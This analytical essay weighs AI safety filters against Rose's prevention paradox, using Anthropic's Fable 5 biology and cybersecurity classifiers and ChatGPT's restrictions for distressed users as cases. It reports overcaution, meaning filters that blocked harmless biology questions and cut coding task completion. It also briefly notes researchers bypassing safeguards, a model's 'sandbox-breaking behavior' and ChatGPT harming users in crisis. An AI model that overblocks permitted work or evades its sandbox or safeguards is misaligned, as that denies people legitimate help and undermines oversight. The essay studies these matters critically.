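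The second distribution probably does more harm, even though the number of flags is the same. Someone flagged twice a year rewords the question and forgets about it, but a user flagged every other day may have to keep a second AI system at hand or stop using the first one for the main part of their job. The earlier calculations assumed that every false refusal costs $5. Each one probably costs the frequently flagged user more, because the tool has become unreliable as well as annoying.

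Rates per request also understate the effect on long tasks. An AI agent writing software might make 200 requests in one session. If each has an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, almost 10% of such sessions will include at least one flag. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of requests, partly because it counts sessions and partly because those safeguards also covered many more subjects.

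The 5% is an average over very different people. It could result if every user had a fallback in one session out of 20, or if one session in 20 was about biology and all of those ended in a fallback.

### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

For biologists, the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 was close to the second case. Anthropic had long used classifiers to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. At the launch, it said it was no longer sure this was enough, because its models had become better at real scientific work and it worried about well-resourced people seeking help with very risky research. So it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. By August, the company said the launch filter had blocked almost all biology queries.

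Anthropic knew that most of those requests were harmless. In its August account, it sorts biology requests into four bands: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. Anthropic meant the filter to stop the first two. The third was the safety margin, which was very wide at launch. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline with further testing.

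Users complained at once. beSpacific's *Anthropic's Ambitious Claims Versus Reality* cites reports from the technology site The Verge that Fable 5 often handed the weaker model questions such as what mitochondria are and how mRNA vaccines work. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the filter in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched him to the weaker model on the first turn. The news site Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

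These anecdotes can't show how often each problem occurred, but they are consistent with Anthropic's own description of the filter. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* adds that the overblocking became a running joke (one observer quipped that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made") and that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task.

The strict filter ran for only about 40 days, because export controls took Fable 5 offline from 12 June to 1 July. Anthropic replaced it in early August, after it had rewritten the classifier's *constitution*, the rules for what to block and allow, and spelled out harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Much the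 same method had helped Sharma and colleagues reduce refusals in 2025.

The change cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products in tests. Anthropic expected it to help people who wanted to understand symptoms, interpret lab results or learn biology, and to give healthcare professionals more support with clinical tasks. This suggests that doctors and worried patients had been getting the weaker model's answers to questions with little or no connection to weapons.

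Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. When it announced Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic also applied the 85% figure more narrowly, to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, and said that queries about life sciences research and development would still go to its Opus models.

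A cut of this kind can concentrate the remaining burden. Suppose that 90 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch came from elementary questions and 10 from professional research. Cutting the elementary fallbacks by 85% leaves 13 or 14, while all 10 of the researchers' fallbacks remain. Total fallbacks fall by about three-quarters, but the researchers' share rises from 10% to more than 40%.

The fallbacks that no longer happen were also the ones that mattered least to users. An older model can explain mitochondria well, so a student who got its answer lost very little. A researcher loses much more, because a fallback takes away Fable 5's advantages in research. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's own scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Anthropic also said that Mythos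 5 sped up parts of its drug design work about tenfold. The loss may have shrunk a little since launch, because biology fallbacks now go to the newer Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

Counting only what companies call false positives also leaves out some users with harmless requests. Anthropic uses the term for flags on requests that it meant to allow. It means to stop dual-use research, so when a vaccine scientist asks a legitimate question about virology and gets the weaker model, the classifier has worked as intended. For the scientist, this is still a false refusal, because the model they chose didn't answer a harmless request. A company could therefore eliminate false positives, as Anthropic defines them, without helping these users.

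Whether the launch filter was unfair to biologists depends on the alternative. Anthropic says that without a very broad filter it would have had to hold the model back for weeks or months. Biologists would then have kept using Opus, which is what fallback gave them anyway. Compared with a delay, they lost little and people in other fields gained a great deal. But biologists fell behind people in those fields, and the comparison with a delay becomes a weaker defence the longer the filter lasts. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Five months after the first launch, Fable still blocked most biology research tasks, and researchers who wanted more access had to apply through a verification programme.

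### Programmers, security workers and others

By the autumn, cybersecurity probably accounted for more blocks than biology, although biology drew most of the jokes. Pogorelec reports that blocks fell from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 by about 60% in cybersecurity, 40% in biology and 55% overall. If nearly all blocks were in those two subjects, these figures imply that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity, though this is a rough estimate because the published percentages are rounded. Security workers need not outnumber biologists for this to be true, because programmers use these models heavily and ordinary programming can look a lot like hacking.

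Anthropic made this problem worse in the summer. After Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. But Anthropic also said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code that had caused concern. If so, the new classifier did little to reduce the danger from hackers. Programmers may still have benefited, because the government lifted its export controls once the work was done.

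In September, Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities, and it partly attributed the 60% fall in cybersecurity false positives to this change. Some of the fall therefore came from allowing a previously blocked task, which requires no improvement in a classifier's ability to tell requests apart. The safeguards still redirected some work that both defenders and attackers do: *penetration testing* (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, and scanning compiled programs for flaws.

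Safeguards may reduce the number of tasks a model completes. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, the same underlying model completed 60.9% of the tasks as Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% as Fable 5.1. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) attributes the 5.1-point difference to cybersecurity safeguards that fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If so, the safeguards prevented Fable from completing about one in 12 of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Some of the gap may be chance, since Anthropic put the standard error on a related benchmark at about 4 points. The loss in everyday programming may also be smaller, because the benchmark's tasks are hard.

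Fallback creates a different problem for people who need to know which model they are using. Independent evaluators who tested Fable 5 sometimes got answers from Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. To score Fable 5 on its own, evaluators had to search the logs and remove the tasks that Opus had answered. Anyone who compares models for an employer or needs to reproduce a result could have to do the same.

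AI researchers ran into another limit at Fable 5's launch, which Anthropic had at first hidden from them. When it agreed to make the limit visible, the company told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In a statement to developers, reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, it asked people to report mistaken flags through a command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form. These reports help Anthropic tune the filters, but the users who are flagged most often have the most reports to write, so the work of correcting the filters falls mainly on the people already inconvenienced by them. If those users give up on the product, Anthropic also loses the reports that would have revealed the problem.

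People who ask about sex, identity or self-harm are also likely to face false refusals, because their questions can resemble harmful requests. Someone worried about a suicidal friend may use the same words as someone looking for a method, and a teenager's question about contraception may resemble a request for sexual content. The size of this burden is much less certain. Anthropic's rates for Fable cover cybersecurity and biology, and a filter's error rate on chemistry questions can't be applied to questions about sexuality. Measuring the burden as a few minutes spent rewording also fits these cases poorly, because a person who found it hard to ask once may not ask again.

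## Whether the people who pay are the people protected

A person who asks a chatbot about self-harm and gets a hotline number may be the person the safeguard is meant to protect. When a virologist asks about a virus and gets a weaker model, the filter is meant to protect other people from someone else who might ask the same question. Comparisons with public health tend to obscure this difference. Rose's examples, seat belts and immunisation, distribute burdens and benefits differently from each other, and most AI filters don't closely resemble either.

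### Three patterns of cost and benefit

A seat belt is *self-protection* because it may save the person who puts up with wearing it. Vaccination against an infectious disease is *mutual protection*. Vaccinated people get a sore arm and some immunity, and they often become less likely to infect others, including one another. A filter against weapons misuse is *third-party protection*. It restricts many people to stop a few from harming others, most of whom may never use the system.

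| Pattern | Example outside AI | Example in AI | Who bears the cost | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | Seat belts | Reminders to take a break from a long chat | The user | The same user |
| Mutual protection | Vaccination | Stopping an AI assistant from forwarding a malicious message to other people's assistants | Every user | Every user, and the people they write to |
| Third-party protection | Identity checks on buyers of cold medicines that criminals turn into methamphetamine | Filters on questions about pathogens | Every user, and specialists most | Everyone, including people who never use AI |

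A weapons filter protects the public only by blocking dangerous requests, which makes it different from vaccination, the most tempting comparison. When a vaccine reduces transmission, each extra person who takes it makes an outbreak a little less likely, so even someone at low risk contributes. John notes that many commentators thought it obvious that COVID-19 vaccination should target the vulnerable, although reasoning like Rose's makes it far from obvious that this would do the most for overall health. Blocking a nursing student's question, by contrast, does nothing to prevent a pandemic, because the student was never going to start one. If a company could exempt every harmless user without error, the filter would protect the public just as well, so it is misleading to tell blocked users that they are doing their part.

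The patterns also differ in their arithmetic. Let *b* be the yearly value of a safeguard to each person it protects. As before, *c* is its cost to each user, *N* is the number of users, and *P* is the whole population. If the safeguard protects only its users, and they are all alike:

net benefit = *N* × (*b* − *c*)

This is positive only when *b* is larger than *c*, so a measure that is good for the group is also good for each member. If the safeguard protects everyone:

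net benefit = *P* × *b* − *N* × *c*

This can be positive even when *b* is smaller than *c*. The hypothetical safeguard described earlier was worth having as long as it cost the average user less than $10 a year. But each person's share of the benefit is only $1.25 a year, so a user who loses $5 a year is $3.75 worse off, even though the safeguard does much good.

A user who thinks a weapons filter isn't worth the trouble may be right, at least about their own interests, whereas a driver who thinks the same of a seat belt is usually wrong, because the belt's benefit is real but hard to notice.

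### Trade-offs within one person's life

Thompson (2016), in *Rose's Prevention Paradox*, argues that the paradox's important feature is that its trade-offs are *intra-personal*, meaning that the burdens and benefits of a preventive measure fall on the same individuals. He thinks other writers' solutions fail for this reason. He also concludes that a government can sometimes be justified in not adopting a preventive measure, even one that would greatly benefit the community.

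Suppose a health rule would save one person in a town every ten years, but everyone there knows the risk and would still rather live without the rule. That is a decent reason to leave the rule out, because each resident gets the convenience and accepts the risk, so nobody is sacrificed for someone else's convenience. That reason no longer holds if people in the next town bear the risk instead.

Few AI safeguards meet Thompson's condition. The break reminders that OpenAI added to long ChatGPT sessions come close, as does having a programming assistant ask before it deletes the user's own files. A company can reasonably let users turn these protections off, since doing so mostly endangers their own interests. It can't do the same with a weapons filter, because someone planning to poison others would turn it off.

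Most drivers never have a serious crash, so many people put up with seat belts over a lifetime and only a few benefit. Beforehand, though, each driver has a real chance of being one of those few, so the people who bear the nuisance are also the people protected. If some drivers knew they could never crash, a seat-belt law would inconvenience them without benefiting them. Chatbot restrictions meant to protect users in mental distress raise this problem because the risk varies so much from one user to another.

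### ChatGPT's restrictions for users in distress

In 2025, OpenAI faced growing evidence that ChatGPT was harming some users. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation that found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The family of a teenager who had died also sued the company. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September OpenAI began handling conversations that showed acute distress with models that apply its safety guidelines more consistently.

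OpenAI had also made ChatGPT more cautious with everybody. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in a post reproduced in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) that the company had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive", which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He justified the restrictions by the seriousness of the issue. Some of those users had already cancelled their subscriptions, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Will Soon Roll Back Some Of Its Most Controversial Changes*.

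Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of trouble. The last column converts its percentages into numbers of people.

| Sign of trouble | Share of users in a given week | People per 100 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 |
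| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 |

Some people fall into more than one group, so at most 0.37% of users show any of these signs in a given week. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly.

Whether the safeguards also protect the other 99.6% of users who put up with them depends on how much the group showing suicidal intent changes from week to week, which the weekly figures don't show. If the same people show suicidal intent every week, they make up 0.15% of users over a year, and nearly everyone else is putting up with safeguards that protect strangers. If the group were completely different each week, the yearly share would be 7.8%, and an ordinary user would have good reason to want the protection. The true yearly share is probably somewhere in between.

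The experts who spoke to the Times thought OpenAI might be understating the risk. They said that people prone to delusional thinking were among the most vulnerable, and that studies suggest they could make up 5% to 15% of the population. This is consistent with OpenAI's 0.07%, which measures crises in a particular week rather than a tendency to delusional thinking. But it makes the restrictions look more like seat belts, because many users who are well today may be vulnerable without knowing it. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is 'uneasy' about the way people use ChatGPT* quotes an August post in which Altman wrote that most users can keep reality and role-play apart but "a small percentage cannot". Someone who is losing that ability may not notice, so users' confidence that they don't need protection is weak evidence that they are right.

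Kelleher raises two objections to leaving people to lower their own risk of heart disease through diet and exercise, even though many could do so. Both also apply to the idea that it would be fairer to leave chatbot users to protect themselves, for instance by taking breaks. When the reduction in risk is tiny, it is hard to convince any particular person to make the effort, and declining needn't be irrational. He also worries that officials who have to judge which patients could have helped themselves will end up moralising. Self-help is an even less realistic demand on somebody in the middle of a psychotic episode.

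The restrictions' benefits are less clear than their burdens. OpenAI estimated that its October update cut responses that fell short of its own standards by 65% to 80%, but that figure measures what the chatbot wrote, not how many crises the update prevented. The clinicians who judged sample responses also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A year later, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But its testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and the promised alerts never came. When a self-protection measure fails like this, its users bear the burden without getting the protection, and the institute fears that parents will also become less watchful.

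Altman announced in his October post that OpenAI would relax the restrictions "in most cases" because it had new tools for handling mental health problems. In Rose's terms, the company was moving from a population strategy towards a high-risk strategy. This should spare most users, but OpenAI has to identify the ones at risk, and it admits that a system sensitive enough to be useful will also flag people who are fine. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 0.15% of users with suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 135 and wrongly flag about 1,000. Those 1,000 would get more cautious answers than they needed, but that is a much smaller burden than restricting all 100,000.

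When critics objected to Altman's plan to allow erotica for verified adults, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He also said that the company would still forbid content that harms others and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently (Fortune, 2025). This distinction is sound, though incomplete. Adults can accept a risk to themselves but not on behalf of strangers, and someone in a crisis may be unable to choose freely.

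### How much a tiny benefit should count

A weapons filter takes away something users notice in order to make billions of people each very slightly safer. Philosophers have debated whether such tiny benefits should count in full, mostly by comparing preventive medicine with the *rule of rescue*, the principle that a health service should spend more to save the life of an identifiable patient than to save a *statistical victim*. A statistical victim is a person who will be harmed or spared but whom nobody can name.

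Tony Hope, an Oxford professor of medical ethics, rejected the rule. In a 2001 paper Hope examined six reasons for it and found none convincing. The one he took most seriously was that rescue makes a large difference to one person, while prevention usually makes only a small difference to anyone's chance of dying. People could reasonably give up such a small benefit to save somebody's life. Hope's answer was a thought experiment, which Kelleher recounts, about a miner trapped underground. The larger the rescue party, the smaller the danger to each rescuer:

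| Rescuers | Each rescuer's risk of death | Expected deaths among rescuers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

A willing rescuer would prefer the party of 100,000 because it is the safest for each member, but about ten of them will die to save one miner. Hope thought a health service makes the same mistake if it spends more per year of life gained on kidney dialysis than on preventive drugs such as statins. Each person who goes without statins loses very little, but more of them die as a result than dialysis saves.

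Kelleher shares Hope's preference for prevention but finds three gaps in the argument. First, joining the rescue adds to the rescuers' risk, whereas a health service that doesn't pay for statins leaves an existing risk in place. Second, there may be reasons to save someone besides the badness of death. In the film *Saving Private Ryan*, the army risks several soldiers to spare a mother the loss of a fourth son. Third, many patients who go without statins could get the same benefit from diet and exercise, while in the largest rescue party some deaths are unavoidable.

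Two of these gaps matter much less for a weapons filter. A company that releases a dangerous model without a filter adds to other people's risk, and those people can't lower their risk from an engineered pandemic by eating better. They also have a stronger complaint than Hope's rescuers, because the rescuers volunteered. The miner example is therefore a better argument against dropping a weapons filter than against funding dialysis, but only if the unfiltered model adds danger. If weaker models already give the same help, as Anthropic said of the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found with Fable 5, removing the filter adds little risk to the public.

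Norman Daniels, an American philosopher, gave more weight to how risk is distributed. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), he writes that he initially saw no moral force in the preference for identified victims, but that the arguments on both sides convinced him that reasonable people can disagree. In one of his cases, six people need treatment and there are five tablets. Alice will die unless she gets all five. Each of the others has a 1-in-5 chance of dying from the same disease, and one tablet would remove that risk. Either choice saves one life on average, but Daniels believes we have a stronger obligation to Alice because her risk is concentrated.

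This reasoning uses a method called *pairwise comparison*, which compares the strongest individual claim on one side with each individual claim on the other, without adding claims together. The method explains why most people would rather save one life than cure any number of headaches. It also strongly supports safeguards for users in distress, where a few people may face death and the rest face an irritating chatbot. But it can count against a weapons filter, because each member of the public has a claim based on a 1-in-8-million risk, while somewhere there may be a patient, in Alice's position, whose treatment depends on research that the filter delays.

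Daniels would probably not let such a patient's claim block a filter that averts 1,000 expected deaths. According to Kelleher, Daniels suggests that concentrated risk may matter only as a tie-breaker between equal numbers of lives. Kelleher objects that Daniels doesn't explain why. If Alice's claim is so much stronger than anyone else's that it decides the matter when the numbers are equal, it is odd that it stops doing so when one more life is at stake on the other side.

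The bioethicists Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler proposed a simpler solution, in which the person who will die without prevention has as strong a claim as Alice, even though nobody yet knows who that person is. Kelleher rejects this because it makes the strength of a claim depend on luck. Suppose Alice has a 99% chance of dying, a doctor cures someone else's headache instead of treating her, and she happens to survive. Their view implies that she had no claim to help, which Kelleher finds clearly mistaken.

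Kelleher bases his own argument on two imagined automated firing squads. One will kill the only person in front of it, and the other will kill one of 1,000 people, chosen at random. If there is time to stop only one, he sees no moral reason to prefer either, even though the single prisoner's risk is 1,000 times that of anyone in the group. He infers that pairwise comparison is the wrong method for such choices, and that when all else is equal, a tiny benefit to each person is no reason to discount prevention. He isn't sure how far to trust his intuition, but says the rival views he discusses also favour prevention when it saves more lives.

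AI catastrophes add a complication that Kelleher's two guns leave out. Suppose a third gun has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 1,000 people and otherwise does nothing. Expected deaths are still one. Some people would worry less about this gun because it will probably do no harm, while others would worry more because it could kill everybody at once. Kelleher's argument supports a weapons filter only if expected deaths count in the same way here, which his examples don't establish. In another respect, the filter is easier to justify than his preventive medicine, because giving it up would usually gain only convenience and would only occasionally save somebody's life.

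John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, applies *ex-ante contractualism* to the conflict he sees between doing the most good and protecting those most at risk. This theory favours the policy that satisfies the strongest individual claim, judged by what each person could expect from the policy in advance. John finds that the theory matches common intuitions in many prevention paradox cases, but he thinks it may be impossible to reconcile with all of those intuitions. He treats it as one part of an ethics of risk.

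A weapons filter shows the weakness of ex ante contractualism. Each member of the public can expect a benefit worth $1.25 a year, while a researcher who gets 125 false refusals a year, at $5 each, loses $625. If nobody has a stronger claim than the researcher's, the filter is unjustified under the theory, even though it averts 1,000 expected deaths a year. Korbinian Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that the theory has far-reaching implications that its supporters would find very hard to accept. He recommends comparing claims *ex post*, by how people's lives would actually turn out. This approach would keep the filter, because a death in a pandemic outweighs any researcher's blocked questions. Applied strictly, though, it might also rule out car trips for pleasure, because some of them will certainly kill someone.

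Neither version of the theory gives a complete rule, but the researcher's complaint still holds. A large total benefit justifies having some filter, but not leaving one group with a loss that the company could reduce without exposing the public to more danger.

### When the alternative is no release

In all these comparisons, the assumed alternative is the same model without a filter. But according to Anthropic, the alternative to launching Fable 5 with a broad biology filter was to delay the launch.

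If the biology filter allows Fable 5 to be released sooner, even a programmer who never triggers it benefits. Biologists gain something too, since they can use the model for other work. Every user then benefits, so the number needed to treat falls to one. This also removes much of the prevention paradox, because users get a definite, immediate benefit as well as a tiny reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

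However, users benefit only from the extra months of access. Suppose the new model is worth $20 a month more to a user than the best alternative, and the filter allows its release three months earlier. The user gains $60. If the filter then costs that user $5 a month more than a better one would have, the extra cost cancels the gain after a year. A user who can switch to a rival's equally good model gains almost nothing from the early release.

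A deeper problem is that the company decides what it would do without the filter, so any company could defend a clumsy filter by saying that it would otherwise have released nothing. That claim is credible only if there is independent reason to think the company would have withheld the model.

Users lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 after the US government imposed export controls on it. As Anthropic understood it, the government acted because it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic worked on a stricter classifier. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who tied the decision to a new evaluation of the risks the models "now presented". Doubts about a model's safeguards can therefore lead to everyone losing access to it, and stricter safeguards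 may help restore that access.

But the episode also shows that a strict filter does not guarantee access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that many users had already complained that the safeguards were too broad. The company and outside testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen as minor and already known. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading companies.

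Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. But if the company was right, the model's return benefited users but is not evidence that the new classifier made anyone safer. A reliable check on nationality would also have kept American customers online, without a better filter.

Anthropic's pause in November is better evidence that a company will hold a model back by choice. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Postponing products can lose Anthropic sales, unlike its statement in August that it would have delayed Fable 5. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which its chief executive,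 Dario Amodei, called a "very substantial" delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But the main purposes of the training delay were to secure the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned, and to improve its alignment, so it is weaker evidence about filters.

During such a pause, any safeguard improvement that brings the next release closer benefits every user who wants the new model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 by making the filter broad enough, but the pause also suggests it no longer thought that alone would be enough for its newest models. Anthropic did not intend to stop altogether. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

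If the company would really have delayed the release without a crude filter, that is a reasonable defence of using one at launch, but only until a better filter is ready.

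## Why prevented harm goes unseen

Users would notice a better filter because it would refuse fewer of their harmless requests. If it also stopped more attacks, they would not see that, and the company usually would not know either.

### What each outcome leaves behind

A user who gets a false refusal sees the message, knows the question was innocent and can post a screenshot. A prevented attack leaves almost no evidence. There is no event to report, and nobody can identify the people who would have died, so none of them can speak up for the filter. Even if a would-be attacker gave up, it may have been for some other reason. Doctors who prevent heart attacks also get few thanks, as Rose observed, but they can point to a falling death rate.

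A log of blocked requests does not show how much harm a filter prevented, because most of those requests would not have led to an attack anyway. Suppose a filter correctly blocks 1,000 dangerous requests, each from a different person. Of these people, 100 meant harm, the answer would have made a difference to 10 of those 100, and only one of the 10 had no other source. If that person had a 1-in-100 chance of success, the filter prevented 0.01 attacks on average. If the attack would have killed a million people, that is 10,000 expected deaths averted. Yet there is a 99% chance that the blocks prevented no attack, and the log would look the same either way.

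A year without a catastrophe is also poor evidence of whether a safeguard works. The hypothetical safeguard described earlier cut the yearly probability of a catastrophe from 0.3% to 0.2%. The chance of a year without one is therefore 99.8% if the safeguard works and 99.7% if it does nothing. Someone who started out 50% confident that it works should be about 50.5% confident after 20 years without a catastrophe.

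### Named and statistical victims

Psychologists have a further explanation, which is that people care less about victims they cannot identify. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that a particular person's death arouses anxiety, guilt and awe, most of which disappears when the death is statistical. If that is right, a safeguard that saves only statistical victims will get too little support even from people who believe it works. (Whether such victims *should* count for less is the philosophical question discussed above.)

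Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested the idea without telling people anything about the victim. They gave students $10 each, then took it back from half of them by lottery. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it, known only by a number. Students who drew that number before deciding gave $3.42 on average, and students who drew it afterwards gave $2.12. In a second experiment, 234 people in Pittsburgh who had earned $5 for a survey could donate some of it towards a house for a needy family. None of them knew which family it was. They gave $2.93 on average if the letter said the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 if it said the charity had yet to choose.

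The best-known result comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), which offered 121 people on a university campus the chance to give part of a $5 payment to Save the Children. People who saw a photograph and short description of one girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read facts about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. The researchers also explained this bias to half the participants before asking for money. This made people less generous overall, because it cut gifts to the girl to $1.36 and left gifts to the statistical victims almost unchanged, at $1.26.

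Later research found a much smaller effect. Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis of 41 studies, *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and helping, so identification accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in helping. The effect was reliable mainly in narrow conditions, such as an appeal for money with a photograph of a child in poverty. One of the largest studies included, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

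The famous experiment has also failed to replicate. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a 2024 attempt by Maier and colleagues that found no effect. Based on their confidence interval, identification explains at most 0.3% of the variation in donations. They also reanalysed the 2016 meta-analysis, correcting for journals' preference for positive results, and the average correlation shrank to 0.002.

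One reason may be that the original appeals differed in too many ways. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) points out that the girl's appeal had a picture, told a story, explained how the money would help her and concerned only a child. The statistical appeal had no picture, used bullet points, gave no such explanation and included adults. The paper's two experiments, with 924 and 1,085 people, addressed these differences and found no significant difference between appeals for one person and appeals for many. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 people, in which more identifying detail changed people's feelings but did not raise their hypothetical donations. In the first study, people offered an average of $64 to a group of 20 poor children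 when they saw a photograph of one of them and $73 when they did not, a difference that chance could explain.

There is better support for *compassion fade*, the related idea that people become less willing to help as the number of victims grows. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples and 13,259 people, reports a negative effect of group size. But this research mostly concerns charity, and safeguards are more like public policies. Hart and colleagues cite earlier work by Shanto Iyengar in which Americans supported welfare programmes more after seeing statistics about poverty than after a story about one poor person. A company that used one victim's story to justify its weapons filter might therefore gain no support. Even users who cared equally about every victim would doubt the filter, because they would lack evidence of the harm it prevented.

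### Judging a tiny risk

People also find it hard to tell one very small probability from another. In experiments published in 2001, Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman told people about a chemical plant whose yearly risk of causing a death was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. People who saw only one of these figures rated the plant about equally risky, whichever figure it was. The figure affected their ratings only when it came with detailed comparisons to more familiar dangers. If the same holds for AI safeguards, a user who hears that a filter lowers everybody's risk by 1 in 8 million will react much like one who hears 1 in 800,000.

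The average reaction can also be misleading. In laboratory auctions that Gary McClelland and colleagues ran in the early 1990s, participants bid for insurance against a 1% chance of losing money. Some bid nothing, and others bid far more than the expected loss. An AI company may face a similar split between users who treat the danger as zero and users who think no safeguard is strict enough.

How people learn about a risk also affects how much weight they give it. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by sampling its outcomes. Those who read the odds tended to give rare outcomes too much weight, while those who sampled gave them too little, partly because many had never seen one. Someone who samples 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing a 1-in-1,000 outcome. Safety researchers mostly encounter catastrophe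 in descriptions they read and write, while users learn from thousands of conversations in which nothing terrible happens, so the two groups could disagree even if both reason as people normally do.

Small and Loewenstein describe earlier studies in which people cared more about a given number of deaths when it made up a larger share of the group at risk. A disease that kills all 100 people in a group is much more disturbing than one that kills 100 people across a country. By the same reasoning, people would care less about the harm a safeguard prevents when the potential victims are the whole world.

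### Does success breed complacency?

A precaution can lose support because it works, an effect known as the preparedness paradox. Whooping cough in Japan is a standard example. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, nearly 80% of Japanese children were vaccinated in 1974, when the country had 393 cases and no deaths. By 1976, only about 10% of infants were getting the vaccine. In 1979, there were more than 13,000 cases and 41 deaths.

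This collapse had causes besides the vaccine's success. Two infants had died after vaccination in the winter of 1974–75, and the government briefly suspended the programme. But the rarity of whooping cough made the scare more persuasive, because parents were comparing two reported deaths from the vaccine with none from the disease. The right comparison was with the deaths whooping cough would have caused without vaccination, which no parent could see.

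However, dropping a precaution once the danger has receded is sometimes reasonable. Smallpox did not return to the United States after the country ended routine vaccination in 1972, when the disease had been absent for more than two decades and the vaccine was killing several Americans a year.

The dispute over the year-2000 computer bug is harder to settle. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might have read "00" as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that the United States spent about $100 billion on repairs. When 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures, some people concluded that the repairs had worked and others that the threat had been a hoax.

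The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and organisations that had done little about the Y2K bug also had few problems, which gives the sceptics some support. Italy and Russia, for instance, started late and spent far less than the United States. But they relied less on computers, and they benefited from other countries' spending because much of their imported software had already been repaired by foreign suppliers. Some systems also failed, including a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The essential repairs were probably worth making, but a good deal of the remaining money probably went on systems that people could have fixed after they failed.

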